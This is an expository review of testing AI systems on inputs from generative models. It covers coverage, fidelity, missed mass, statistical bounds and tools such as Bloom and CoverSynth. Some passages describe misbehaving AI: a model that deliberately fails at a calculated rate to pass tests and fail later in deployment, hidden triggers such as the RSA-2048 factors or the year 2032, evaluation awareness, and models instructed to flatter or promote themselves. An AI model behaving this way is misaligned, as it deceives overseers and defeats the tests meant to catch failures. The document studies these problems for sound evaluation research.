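# Testing AI systems on inputs made by generative models: coverage, fidelity and diversity

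## Generated test inputs and how they are judged

Testers usually judge an AI system by running it on a fixed collection of examples, the test set, and counting how often its answers are right. Because the test set holds only what somebody happened to record and label, testers also make inputs by machine. Increasingly they use generative models, which train on a collection of images, texts or videos and then produce new ones of the same kind. The generated inputs may be photographs, typed requests, whole conversations, or video of a room that changes as a robot moves through it. The value of such a test depends on how realistic the inputs are and how much of the real variety they cover, and a generator can be good at one and bad at the other.

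### A test set with too few nights

Biologists use forest cameras that take a picture when something warm moves past. Many of the pictures are empty, and a classifier that filters those out saves processing power. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used such a collection to show how a gap in a test set can mislead testers. On a test set of 864 daytime images and 100 night images, they compared a classifier trained only on daytime images with one trained on both. The day-only classifier scored slightly higher, with an F1 of about 0.70 against 0.69. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a high score requires both few misses and few false alarms.) On real night images alone, however, the day-only classifier scored about 0.07 and the other about 0.45, so a tester relying on the first result would have picked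 a classifier that hardly works at night.

The team then used an image-to-image model to redraw the daytime pictures as night pictures of the same scenes. The two classifiers scored about 0.10 and 0.45 on these, close to their scores on real night images. Adding the generated images to the test set reversed the classifiers' ranking, with the day-only classifier scoring roughly 0.59 and the other 0.64. Adding real night images instead gave 0.60 and 0.65.

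Hashemi and colleagues trained the image-to-image model on real night images from the same collection, so a tester with no night images could not have used their method.

Sometimes the right way to fill a gap in a test set is to photograph the missing conditions, but this is slow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, noted that most of the prominent driving image sets consist largely of clear daytime scenes, and drove around Switzerland for several days to record fog, night, rain and snow. They collected 1,006 night images and 1,000 snow images, and labelling each image pixel by pixel took 3.3 hours on average. They recorded each condition separately, so the set has no images of snow at night. A driving system could therefore do well on all 4,006 images without being tested on a snowy road after dark.

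Physical safety tests of robots can be dangerous. To see whether a robot will put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, someone has to set out a real stove and real glass. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) gives the risk of harm to the robot, its surroundings and people as a reason for testing robots in generated video.

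### The terms

The *system under test* is the AI system whose behaviour the tester wants to measure, such as the animal classifier in the first example. The *generator* is the generative model, or chain of models, that makes the inputs. The *deployment distribution* consists of the inputs the system will receive in use and how often each occurs. The tester only ever has a sample of it, often a lopsided one. A *plausible input* is one that could occur in use, whether or not it appears in any collected data. For example, snow at night is plausible for a car in Switzerland, even though ACDC has no picture of it.

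*Fidelity* is how closely individual generated inputs resemble inputs that could really occur. *Diversity* is how varied the generated inputs are, compared with real ones. Suppose a camera in a northern forest takes pictures on clear days, on clear nights, in snow by day and in snow by night. A generator that makes only clear-night pictures, which an expert cannot tell from real ones, has high fidelity and low diversity. A second generator makes pictures in all four conditions, with animals of every sort at every distance, so its diversity is high. Its fidelity is low because the falling snow looks smeared and the night pictures are in full colour, which this camera's never are.

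*Coverage* is the share of the deployment distribution, by frequency, that the generator can produce. *Missed mass* is the share that it never or almost never produces. The clear-night generator has a coverage of at most 30 per cent, and possibly less because it may be repeating the same few nights, so its missed mass is at least 70 per cent. The two figures can add up to more than 100 per cent, because a kind of picture that the generator can make, but makes only once in a million tries, counts in both. The rival generator's coverage is harder to state. It makes pictures for every condition, but if none of its snow pictures looks like anything the camera could take, it covers almost none of the snow conditions.

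"Coverage" often has another meaning in software testing research. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published since 2017, and in much of that work coverage refers to how much of the model's inner workings a test exercises. One example is neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the test inputs activate above some threshold. This differs from coverage of the deployment distribution because unrealistic images can activate neurons too.

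Low-fidelity test images can make a system look better or worse than it is. Hashemi and colleagues showed this by deliberately using the wrong generator. Most night pictures from the forest cameras are grey infrared images, while night pictures from a car are in colour, dark with harsh bright lights. When the team redrew the forest pictures with a model trained on driving images, the two classifiers scored about 0.28 and 0.34, compared with 0.07 and 0.45 on real night pictures. The worse classifier therefore got about four times its real score, and the better one scored too low. When the team redrew driving scenes with the forest model, two systems that detect objects on the road still scored within about 0.01 of their results on real nights. The fidelity a test needs seems to depend on which image features the system under test relies on, and a person may not be able to judge this by looking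 at the pictures.

In the same study, snow was harder to generate than night. The model that turned clear driving scenes into rainy or snowy ones often did little more than darken the sky and the overall tone, whereas real bad weather also brings wet roads, umbrellas and bare trees. Running two such models one after the other is unlikely to produce snow at night.

Fidelity is also separate from validity. An input is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently label it. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal.

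### Kinds of generator

A *variational autoencoder* has two halves, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. The decoder makes a new image when given a new list. The *latent space* is the space of all such lists.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. One makes images, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones.

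During training, a *diffusion model* learns to reverse a process that adds noise to real images step by step. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture or video.

A *language model* predicts how a text continues. It can write a test question, a request, or one side of a conversation by making these predictions repeatedly.

A *world model* predicts what sensors would show next, given the actions taken. The Gemini Robotics Team built one on Google's video model Veo. It takes a current picture of the scene and a list of the robot's future positions, and returns the pictures that the robot's cameras would record.

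Generative models can only work from what was in their training data, and some use it unevenly. GANs are known for *mode collapse*, where they produce a few typical kinds of output and neglect the rest. According to *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026), the problem gets worse for kinds of image that are already scarce in the training data, which are usually the ones the tester wants. Diffusion models train more stably than GANs and produce more varied images. Language models have their own form of mode collapse.

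### From altered pixels to generated worlds

The early tools changed existing images. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brightened or darkened pictures and covered parts of them, searching for changes that made a network go wrong. In one example, a driving network correctly steers left at a bend, but steers right and into the guardrail when the same picture is slightly darker. Nobody had to label the new pictures, because the team ran several networks built for the same task and looked for inputs on which they disagreed, where at least one had to be wrong.

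However, an altered picture stays close to the original, and Riccio and Tonella point out that this can leave many other regions of valid inputs untested. Bigger changes to the pixels do not solve this, because almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static. One approach was to have a generative model change the whole scene. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an early tool of this kind, DeepRoad, which turned sunny road images foggy or snowy.

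Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, moved the search into the latent space of a variational autoencoder, where a list of numbers represents each image. They changed one number, decoded the list into an image, and kept the change if the image was closer to what they wanted, such as a certain degree of unfamiliarity to the network under test. The same search on raw pixels produced a picture without any overall structure, while the latent-space search produced something that looks like a handwritten digit. They warned that the autoencoder had trained on only a small sample of the plausible images, so its latent space might not match the real space of images well. The same caution applies to every later generator. More recent work such as *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models, which can handle detailed photographs and road scenes.

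Researchers began using language models to write tests in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write prompts for another and used a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. They did this because human testers are expensive, which limits the number and diversity of failures they find. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) had a language model propose tests and a person select the good ones, which then went into the prompt for the next round. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with an earlier tool, although the model's proposals were often invalid and a person had to remove them.

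Since 2025 the generated input has often been a whole interaction. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates a situation around the system under test. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, a related tool, followed in December. The Veo study, also from that month, used generated video in which a robot's control system can act and see the results.

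### Three purposes of a test

People use all these tools under the one name of testing, but they want different things from them.

Testers often want to *find a failure*, and one input is enough for that. If a real road can look like the darkened bend in DeepXplore, the driving network has a fault, even if roads rarely look like that and the generator cannot make many other scenes. Only the fidelity of that one picture matters. Diversity helps the tester find different faults instead of the same one repeatedly, but it can compete with difficulty. Some of the methods that Perez and colleagues tried produced more varied prompts, while others produced prompts that were harder for the target model.

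*Estimating how often failures occur* requires more, because the proportions matter. In the forest camera example, a classifier that fails on half of the pictures of snow at night and on nothing else has a true failure rate of 1.5 per cent. If a generator with perfect fidelity makes the four kinds of picture in equal numbers, the tester will estimate the rate at 12.5 per cent, unless they know the real proportions and correct for them.

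*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built to measure how frequent and how severe a given behaviour is. A researcher describes the behaviour, models write the scenarios and play the users, and a judge model scores each conversation. In the results Anthropic published with the tool, the headline figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Because the scenarios are designed to draw the behaviour out, this figure is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see the behaviour.

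The most demanding aim is to *argue that no failures exist*. The tester has found no failures and has to show that the generator would have produced a failing input if there were one, so the argument depends on the missed mass. The clear-night generator never makes snow, so even a million passing tests from it would not reveal the classifier's one fault. Riccio and Tonella describe the usual reasoning, which is to divide the possible inputs into parts, test every part, and gain confidence if no part shows a failure. That confidence can be no better than the division. If "night" is one part, a batch of clear nights will count as testing it, even though the batch includes no snow.

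Formal verification can prove, without a generator, that a network gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of a given image. That distance is small, however, so a proof for images close to a picture of a clear day does not cover a picture of snow at night.

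## What a clean result on generated inputs shows

When a system passes every generated input, the tester can put an upper limit on how often it will fail in use. Running more tests lowers one part of that limit but not the other, which is the missed mass.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system fails on a share r of the inputs that the generator makes. It then passes a single random input with probability 1 − r, and passes all of n independent inputs with probability (1 − r)^n. If r is 0.03 per cent and n is 10,000, the probability that it passes them all is 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make 10,000 passes even less likely, so a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 inputs can say with 95 per cent confidence that r is at most 0.03 per cent.

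The general formula follows because (1 − r)^n is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The exponential falls to 0.05 when rn is 2.996, so the upper limit on r is almost exactly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99 per cent confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, and if one of the n tests fails, the 95 per cent limit is about 4.7/n.

The rule requires independent tests. If a language model writes 50 variations on each of 200 scenarios, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, then the 10,000 tests provide little more information than 200 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The rule also fails if a tester repairs the system after each failure and reruns the same inputs until they all pass, because the repairs were aimed at those inputs.

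Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for ignoring this randomness and looking only at which inputs produce harm. The rule of three still works if r is the share of responses that fail, but one passing response does not show that a prompt is safe.

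### From generated inputs to real ones

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on generated inputs, but the tester wants to know the failure rate on real ones. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input x in the deployment distribution and q(x) its frequency among the generator's outputs. The tester picks a number W and defines S as the region where p(x) ≤ W × q(x), meaning that each input in S is at most W times as frequent in deployment as among the generator's outputs.

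A failure in use falls either inside S or outside it. Each failing input inside S is at most W times as frequent in use as in the tests, so together these inputs make up at most W × r of real use, and the clean run has limited r to 3/n. Outside S the generator produces too little for the tests to reveal much, so the tester has to allow for the system failing on every input there. The share of real use outside S is the missed mass, and W fixes how rare "almost never" has to be. At 95 per cent confidence, therefore:

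real failure rate ≤ W × 3/n + missed mass

The step inside S is a crude version of an exact identity used in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The real failure rate equals the average of p(x)/q(x) over generated inputs, counting the ratio as zero for inputs that don't fail. A tester who knows the ratio for each input can reweight the results to estimate the real failure rate, which is called importance weighting, but knowing only that the ratio is at most W gives just an upper limit.

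With 10,000 clean tests, a W of 5 and a missed mass of 2 per cent, the first term is 5 × 0.03 per cent, or 0.15 per cent, and the limit on the real failure rate is 2.15 per cent. Increasing the number of clean tests to a million reduces the first term to 0.0015 per cent, but lowers the limit by only about 0.15 percentage points, to just over 2 per cent.

The tester chooses W, and the best value depends on the number of tests. Suppose a forest camera's pictures are 60 per cent clear days, 30 per cent clear nights, 7 per cent snowy days and 3 per cent snowy nights. A generator makes the first three kinds in the right proportions but produces a snowy night only once in 10,000 pictures, so snowy nights are 300 times as frequent in use as in the tests. After 10,000 clean tests, setting W at 300 to include snowy nights gives a limit of 9 per cent. Setting W at 1 and counting snowy nights as missed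 gives a better limit, about 3 per cent. After a million clean tests, about a hundred of them on snowy nights, a W of 300 gives a limit of 0.09 per cent, while a W of 1 still gives about 3 per cent.

A generator that makes the four kinds in equal numbers gives a low upper limit on the failure rate. Clear days are the most under-represented kind, making up 60 per cent of inputs in use but 25 per cent of the tests. No kind is therefore more than 2.4 times as frequent in use as in the tests, so 10,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit at 0.07 per cent. The extra snowy nights would distort an estimate of the failure rate, but they do little to weaken what a clean result shows.

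These figures assume that the generated pictures are as good as real ones. Strictly, the bound applies to inputs that match pixel for pixel. Generated photographs often carry small traces that no camera would leave, and if they all did, none would match a real photograph and the missed mass would be 100 per cent. In practice, testers group inputs into kinds, such as deer on a snowy night, and assume that the system fails as often on generated examples of a kind as on real ones. That assumption did not hold for the forest pictures that Hashemi and colleagues redrew with a driving model. It also would not hold for a system with evaluation awareness, which would behave better on inputs it recognised as tests.

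The tester also has to notice the failures. If a grader misses half of them at random, the first term doubles. Both W and the missed mass are estimated from a limited sample of real inputs, so the 2.15 per cent is only as good as those estimates.

### Whether better generators close the gap

Generative models are improving quickly, but this may not eliminate the problem. A perfect model would have a W of 1 and no missed mass, which leaves only 3/n. Better fit lowers both W and the missed mass in the long run, but training measures average fit, which is not very sensitive to rare inputs.

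The usual measure of fit is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over real inputs, of the natural logarithm of p(x)/q(x), measured in nats. It is zero when the generator matches the deployment distribution exactly and positive otherwise. Language models are trained to make real text as probable as possible on average, which amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the training text and the model's output. Diffusion models are also trained to reduce an average, in their case the average error in removing noise.

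If a region makes up 0.1 per cent of real inputs, and a generator produces it a thousand times too rarely but gets everything else in the right proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. The neglected region adds 0.001 × ln 1000, or 0.0069 nats, and the other inputs, which are now slightly too frequent, subtract 0.0010. A generator that makes 55 day pictures for every 45 night pictures, when the real numbers are equal, has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Training therefore penalises this second error, which would hardly matter to a tester, almost as much as the near-disappearance of a whole kind of input.

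| How often the generator makes the region, compared with its real frequency of 0.1 per cent | Generated inputs per example, on average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10,000 | 0.001 nats |
| A thousandth | 1 million | 0.006 nats |
| A millionth | 1 billion | 0.013 nats |

Training a generator to minimize the KL divergence rules out a complete gap, because the divergence is infinite if the generator never produces some real input. This is a reason to prefer generators trained this way to GANs. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the generator underproduces a region. If it produces a region at a millionth of its real frequency instead of a thousandth, the region becomes a thousand times harder to test, while the penalty roughly doubles.

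A small enough KL divergence would guarantee a small missed mass, but it would have to be very small. The 2 per cent missed mass in the worked example, with a W of 5, can occur with a KL divergence as low as 0.016 nats. A page of text has about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a language model with an average error of only 0.001 nats per token has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats for the page. In the worst case, the missed mass could then be almost half. Real errors are probably spread more evenly than that. The tester can't use the training loss to check whether the KL divergence is small enough, because the loss is the sum of the divergence and the unpredictability of the text itself, which nobody knows exactly.

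The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the same problem for researchers who fit a simple distribution to a network's internal activations. A feature that represents lethality could be very informative about catastrophic behaviour but almost useless for describing typical inputs. Because KL divergence is an average, the fit may leave that feature out. The Center considers finding a measure that is more sensitive to such differences a major open question.

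The system under test may also do poorly on inputs the generator neglects. Like the generator, it was usually trained to do well on average, often on similar data, and both may have seen very few snowy nights. The second term of the bound allows for failure on every missed input, which is pessimistic, but failures are likely among those inputs.

### Searching for any failure

Some kinds of failure are unacceptable even once. Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day. Even with a perfect generator, a million clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

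In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from his research at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger considers how likely a model is to fail at least once after passing its tests. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n passes the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After ten thousand clean tests, there is still a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next ten thousand uses, and a 99 per cent chance in the next million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, but the calculation also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests, which he thinks will be hard to guarantee.

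He also considers a model that fails on purpose, at random, but tries to pass the tests first. With 10,000 tests and 10,000 later uses, its best policy is to fail on about one in 14,000 inputs, which gives it a one in four chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use.

Attackers make the problem worse because they change the deployment distribution. If the generated tests miss inputs that make up 2 per cent of deployment, that figure is reassuring only while the share stays at 2 per cent. An attacker who discovers that the system fails on those inputs can send only inputs of that kind.

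For these reasons Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who advised him on the work, want to search for any input that causes unacceptable behaviour, however rare. They use "unacceptable" narrowly. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are acceptable, but deceiving the people in charge might not be. Christiano hopes that a model can always behave acceptably without its main task becoming much harder. In *adversarial training*, an adversary, which can be a person or another model, looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the developers train the model not to do so. The inputs are *unrestricted*, meaning that, unlike in DeepXplore, they don't have to be small alterations of real examples.

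*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a classifier trained to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. People looked for injuries that the classifier missed, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, and the researchers then trained the classifier on those examples. On ordinary stories, only about 0.003 per cent of the continuations it accepted contained an injury. Yet somebody using the tool could still find a failure in 26 minutes, compared with 13 minutes before the adversarial training. The very low failure rate on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to how hard it was to find a failure on purpose.

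A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the searchers, with all their methods, as a generator, and asking how likely they are to produce a failing input on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three applies, so 10,000 unsuccessful attempts limit that chance to 0.03 per cent. This limit applies only to those searchers, and another group with more time or better tools could have a much higher chance of finding a failure.

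### Inputs that no generator can produce

Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to make. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody knew when he proposed it. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads a text that contains those primes, and then behaves badly. The model can check them with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them first. A generator that writes random digits could in principle produce them, but the probability is so small that no feasible number of tests would help. If someone publishes the primes one day, they will appear in ordinary use.

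Other inputs depend on events that have not happened yet. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write "2032" at the top of a prompt, but a capable model might rely on better evidence, such as several years of consistent news. Nobody can write that news correctly in advance. Hubinger adds a case in which nobody knows whether any input meets the model's condition.

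Although these examples are contrived and don't show that ordinary training produces such models, they show that a failing input may exist even if a very capable adversary searches and doesn't find one. Evaluation awareness is a milder form of the same problem, because the model only has to notice some difference between tests and real use.

However, it is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string is infeasible. But the strings behave as if they were random, so the probability of getting that string is about one in 2^256.

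### Reasoning about descriptions of inputs

To address this, Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe an input without producing it, for example "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, such as a person who can consult the model and inspect its workings, judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if so. This is *relaxed adversarial training*, and he calls the descriptions pseudo-inputs.

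The adversary can't be free to describe just anything. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" describes a failure by definition, so no model could pass on it. Christiano would restrict which descriptions count. Hubinger prefers to multiply two probabilities, the chance that an input matching the description turns up in use and the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If the overseer puts the first at 10 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, the model gets a penalty of 5 per cent. For an acceptable model, the first probability for the description about killing everyone is close to zero, so the penalty is too.

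Both probabilities are hard to judge. The first requires knowledge of the deployment distribution, including parts that nobody has sampled, so it raises the problem of the missed mass again. The second concerns behaviour on inputs that nobody can run, so the overseer has to infer it from the model's internals. Hubinger thinks the approach is unlikely to work without tools for doing this. He worries most about whether there is a model that performs well and is also transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it. In his version the overseer also relies on the model it is checking, so a badly misaligned model could undermine the inspection.

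The Alignment Research Center sees its work on estimating rare failures as a way to do this kind of relaxation. *Competing with sampling* illustrates what it hopes for with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million. Finding one such catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18 inputs. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million, and multiplying the results gives the probability of the catastrophe. But if the conditions are not independent and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

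So far researchers have tested such methods on small models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text of a given kind, such as a string of hexadecimal characters, would make a chosen token the top prediction of language models with one, two and four layers. They had measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using over four billion random inputs. Each method could use about 65,000 runs. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the chosen token, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding such an input, was less accurate but still beat plain sampling.

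That ranking needs a qualification, because the search methods often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton handled the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added a new method that moves step by step through the space of activations towards the rare outcome. The older activation method's estimates were too high on average. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but they varied more and were sometimes much too low. The older method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Someone who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, since a false alarm does less harm than wrongly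 estimating the risk as zero.

There has been more progress on untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate distribution through a simple network with random weights, without running any particular input. When the network is wide, the method gives better estimates than random sampling. Trained networks are harder because their parts depend on one another in ways that a simple approximation loses. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two results agree. They always will, but a method that models one layer at a time, and doesn't detect that the two computations are the same, will estimate the chance of agreement at 50 per cent.

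Inspecting a finished model may not be enough either. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, says this would make inspection hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans instead to watch the model during training and record its structure as it forms. It eventually aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having seen an input that causes one.

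The overview also says that the Center has spent very little time on real input distributions. A model's weights don't determine how often people will ask it for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure that from examples of real use. Even a perfect method for analysing the model would then give a failure rate only for the inputs those examples represent, which could leave out kinds of input that nobody had collected.

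## Spreading generated tests over the input space

Running more tests from the same generator does not reduce its missed mass, so testers also try to control what the generator makes. For images, they can search a latent space. For text, they usually list the ways in which inputs differ and have a language model write inputs for each variation. This spreads the tests over the listed differences, but everything else about the inputs depends on the language models, and their outputs tend to be repetitive.

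### Attribute grids

Suppose an online shop wants to test an assistant that answers customers. The tester lists the attributes on which messages vary: what the customer wants, the language, the mood, the length, which details are missing, and how far the request goes against the shop's rules. Each attribute gets a few values. For example, the mood might be friendly, neutral, worried, sarcastic or furious. The tester then chooses combinations of values and has a language model write a message for each. Finally, the tester removes near-duplicates, often by comparing *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

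*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, a system that automates these steps, mainly to produce training data. A model proposes the attributes and expands each one into a tree, so that "cat type" branches into domestic and wild cats and eventually into breeds. It also determines which branches can be combined, to avoid requests such as a horror novel for toddlers. Simula then draws a combination, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast, and turns it into an instruction to write a haiku about an adventurous house cat. Finally, the model checks whether the result is a haiku about the right kind of cat.

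The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Six attributes with five values each give 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. *Pairwise testing*, a method from ordinary software testing, uses a much smaller set of tests in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 375 to cover. One test covers 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests.

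For six attributes with five values each, 25 well-chosen combinations are enough to cover every pair of values from two different attributes. The tester numbers each attribute's values from 0 to 4 and lets the first two attributes, a and b, run through all 25 combinations. The other four attributes are set to the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. Every pair then occurs exactly once. Picking 25 combinations at random would cover only about 64 per cent of the pairs.

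Pairwise testing assumes that most failures depend on one or two values. Suppose the assistant pays a refund twice, but only when a furious customer writes in Portuguese and leaves out the order number. This failure depends on three values together, and the 25 tests include only a fifth of all such triples.

| Values that must occur together | Possible sets of values | Sets included in the 25 tests |
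|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 375 (100 per cent) |
| 3 | 2,500 | 500 (20 per cent) |
| 4 | 9,375 | 375 (4 per cent) |
| 6 | 15,625 | 25 (0.16 per cent) |

A larger set of 125 well-chosen tests covers every triple of values. But even when the set includes the combination that triggers a fault, one message may not reveal it. If the assistant fails on half of the messages with a certain pair of values, and only one test contains that pair, the tester has an even chance of missing the fault. The tests also give each value equal weight, so the share of tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

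An attribute that nobody listed stays untested, because the language model fills it in with whatever it usually writes. If the shop's tester did not vary who sends the message, nearly every message will probably come from the buyer. The assistant could give a buyer's address to anyone who claims to be the buyer's husband, and testing all 15,625 combinations might not reveal the fault.

A language model can help with the list, but it leaves things out too. Davidson and colleagues compared trees written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with six that experts had made. The model's trees contained about three quarters of the experts' branches when it proposed branches repeatedly and criticised its own proposals, and about half when it was given a single request. On conceptual topics, such as types of harm, the model also added relevant branches that the experts had left out, nearly as many as the experts had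 listed. Combining the two lists therefore seems better than relying on either alone. A missing branch near the top of the tree does the most damage, because everything below it is missing too.

Any measurement based on the list also misses whatever the list leaves out. Davidson and colleagues found that Simula's data nearly always covered more of the tree than real datasets did, but the same model had written both the tree and the data, which gave the generated data an advantage.

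### Anthropic's Bloom

Bloom leaves most decisions about variety to a language model. The researcher supplies a *seed*, a configuration file that describes one behaviour, sets options such as conversation length, and can include example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages.

In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters, which the later stages reuse. In *ideation*, a model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, instructions for the system under test, and an example of how the behaviour might appear. In *rollout*, a model writes the opening message for each scenario, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the system calls. It stops when the behaviour has appeared or the conversation reaches its maximum length. In *judgment*, a model scores each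 transcript for the behaviour, and can also score other qualities such as realism. Another model, the meta-judge, reports on the whole set.

A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. With a setting of 0.2 and 50 tests, the ideation model writes ten base scenarios and four variations of each. Variations of the same scenario are not independent tests, so 50 passes might show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, as ten independent passes would. Fifty independent passes would lower that bound to about 6 per cent.

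Gupta and colleagues measured how much scores varied between the five versions of each scenario. Scenarios with a very high or very low average score varied little, so four of the five versions added almost nothing. Repetition was useful for scenarios with a middling average, whose scores varied a lot because small differences in the conversation could change the result. The meta-judge also gave higher diversity scores to sets with a higher diversity setting, so it can detect repetition within a set, but it can't measure how much of real use the set leaves out.

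To check that Bloom detects what it should, the team instructed Claude models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or defending the interests of inanimate objects. Bloom separated the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can find behaviours that a model shows frequently, but little evidence that it can find those that appear only in unusual situations, because the team instructed the models to behave oddly in general.

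The choice of ideation model strongly affected which tests Bloom wrote. The team had four models write 100 questions each for a test of political bias. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the new questions more partisan in both directions. Letting the model consult the two main parties' websites made the questions neutral and almost entirely about policy.

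None of these set-ups produced many questions about culture, although it was one of the three types the team counted. Switching models or pooling all four would still have left culture poorly covered.

The rollout model also affected the results. For three of the odd behaviours, Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios, and four models each played them out. One behaviour was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most rollout models, the instructed system scored about six points higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 it scored only about one point higher. The scenarios were identical, so the difference came from how GPT-5 played them out. Testing conversations therefore takes more than a varied set of scenarios, because everything the simulated user says later is also a generated input.

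Anyone who reports a Bloom score should include the seed, as Anthropic recommends. Two Bloom scores for the same behaviour aren't comparable if different models wrote or ran the tests.

### Making coverage an explicit goal

*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) leaves fewer of these decisions to the language model. The data company Scale AI published the tool in October 2026. It writes questions for testing systems that search an organisation's documents, using only the documents and no existing questions.

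CoverSynth first has a model label the ideas in each passage, and a program groups related passages into clusters. The model also infers what kinds of people would search these documents. CoverSynth sets the passages, kind of user, question type and number of search steps before asking a model to write each question. The eight question types include looking up a fact, comparing two things, and working out whether a rule applies. The model has to quote its evidence, and a program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source.

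CoverSynth chooses documents that have few questions so far when it writes new ones. It also writes questions that can't be answered from the documents, by changing one thing in a question that can, such as removing the detail that makes it unambiguous. For these unanswerable questions, it sets a quota for each value of each attribute and always works next on the value furthest below its quota.

Quotas need fewer tests than a full grid, but they guarantee less coverage than pairwise testing. With six attributes of five values each, 25 tests could meet a quota of five tests per value by repeating five combinations five times each. They would cover only 75 of the 375 pairs of values. Sharma and colleagues therefore check afterwards how evenly the answerable questions are spread over combinations of question type and search structure. Their measure is 1 if every possible combination has the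 same number of questions and 0 if one combination has them all.

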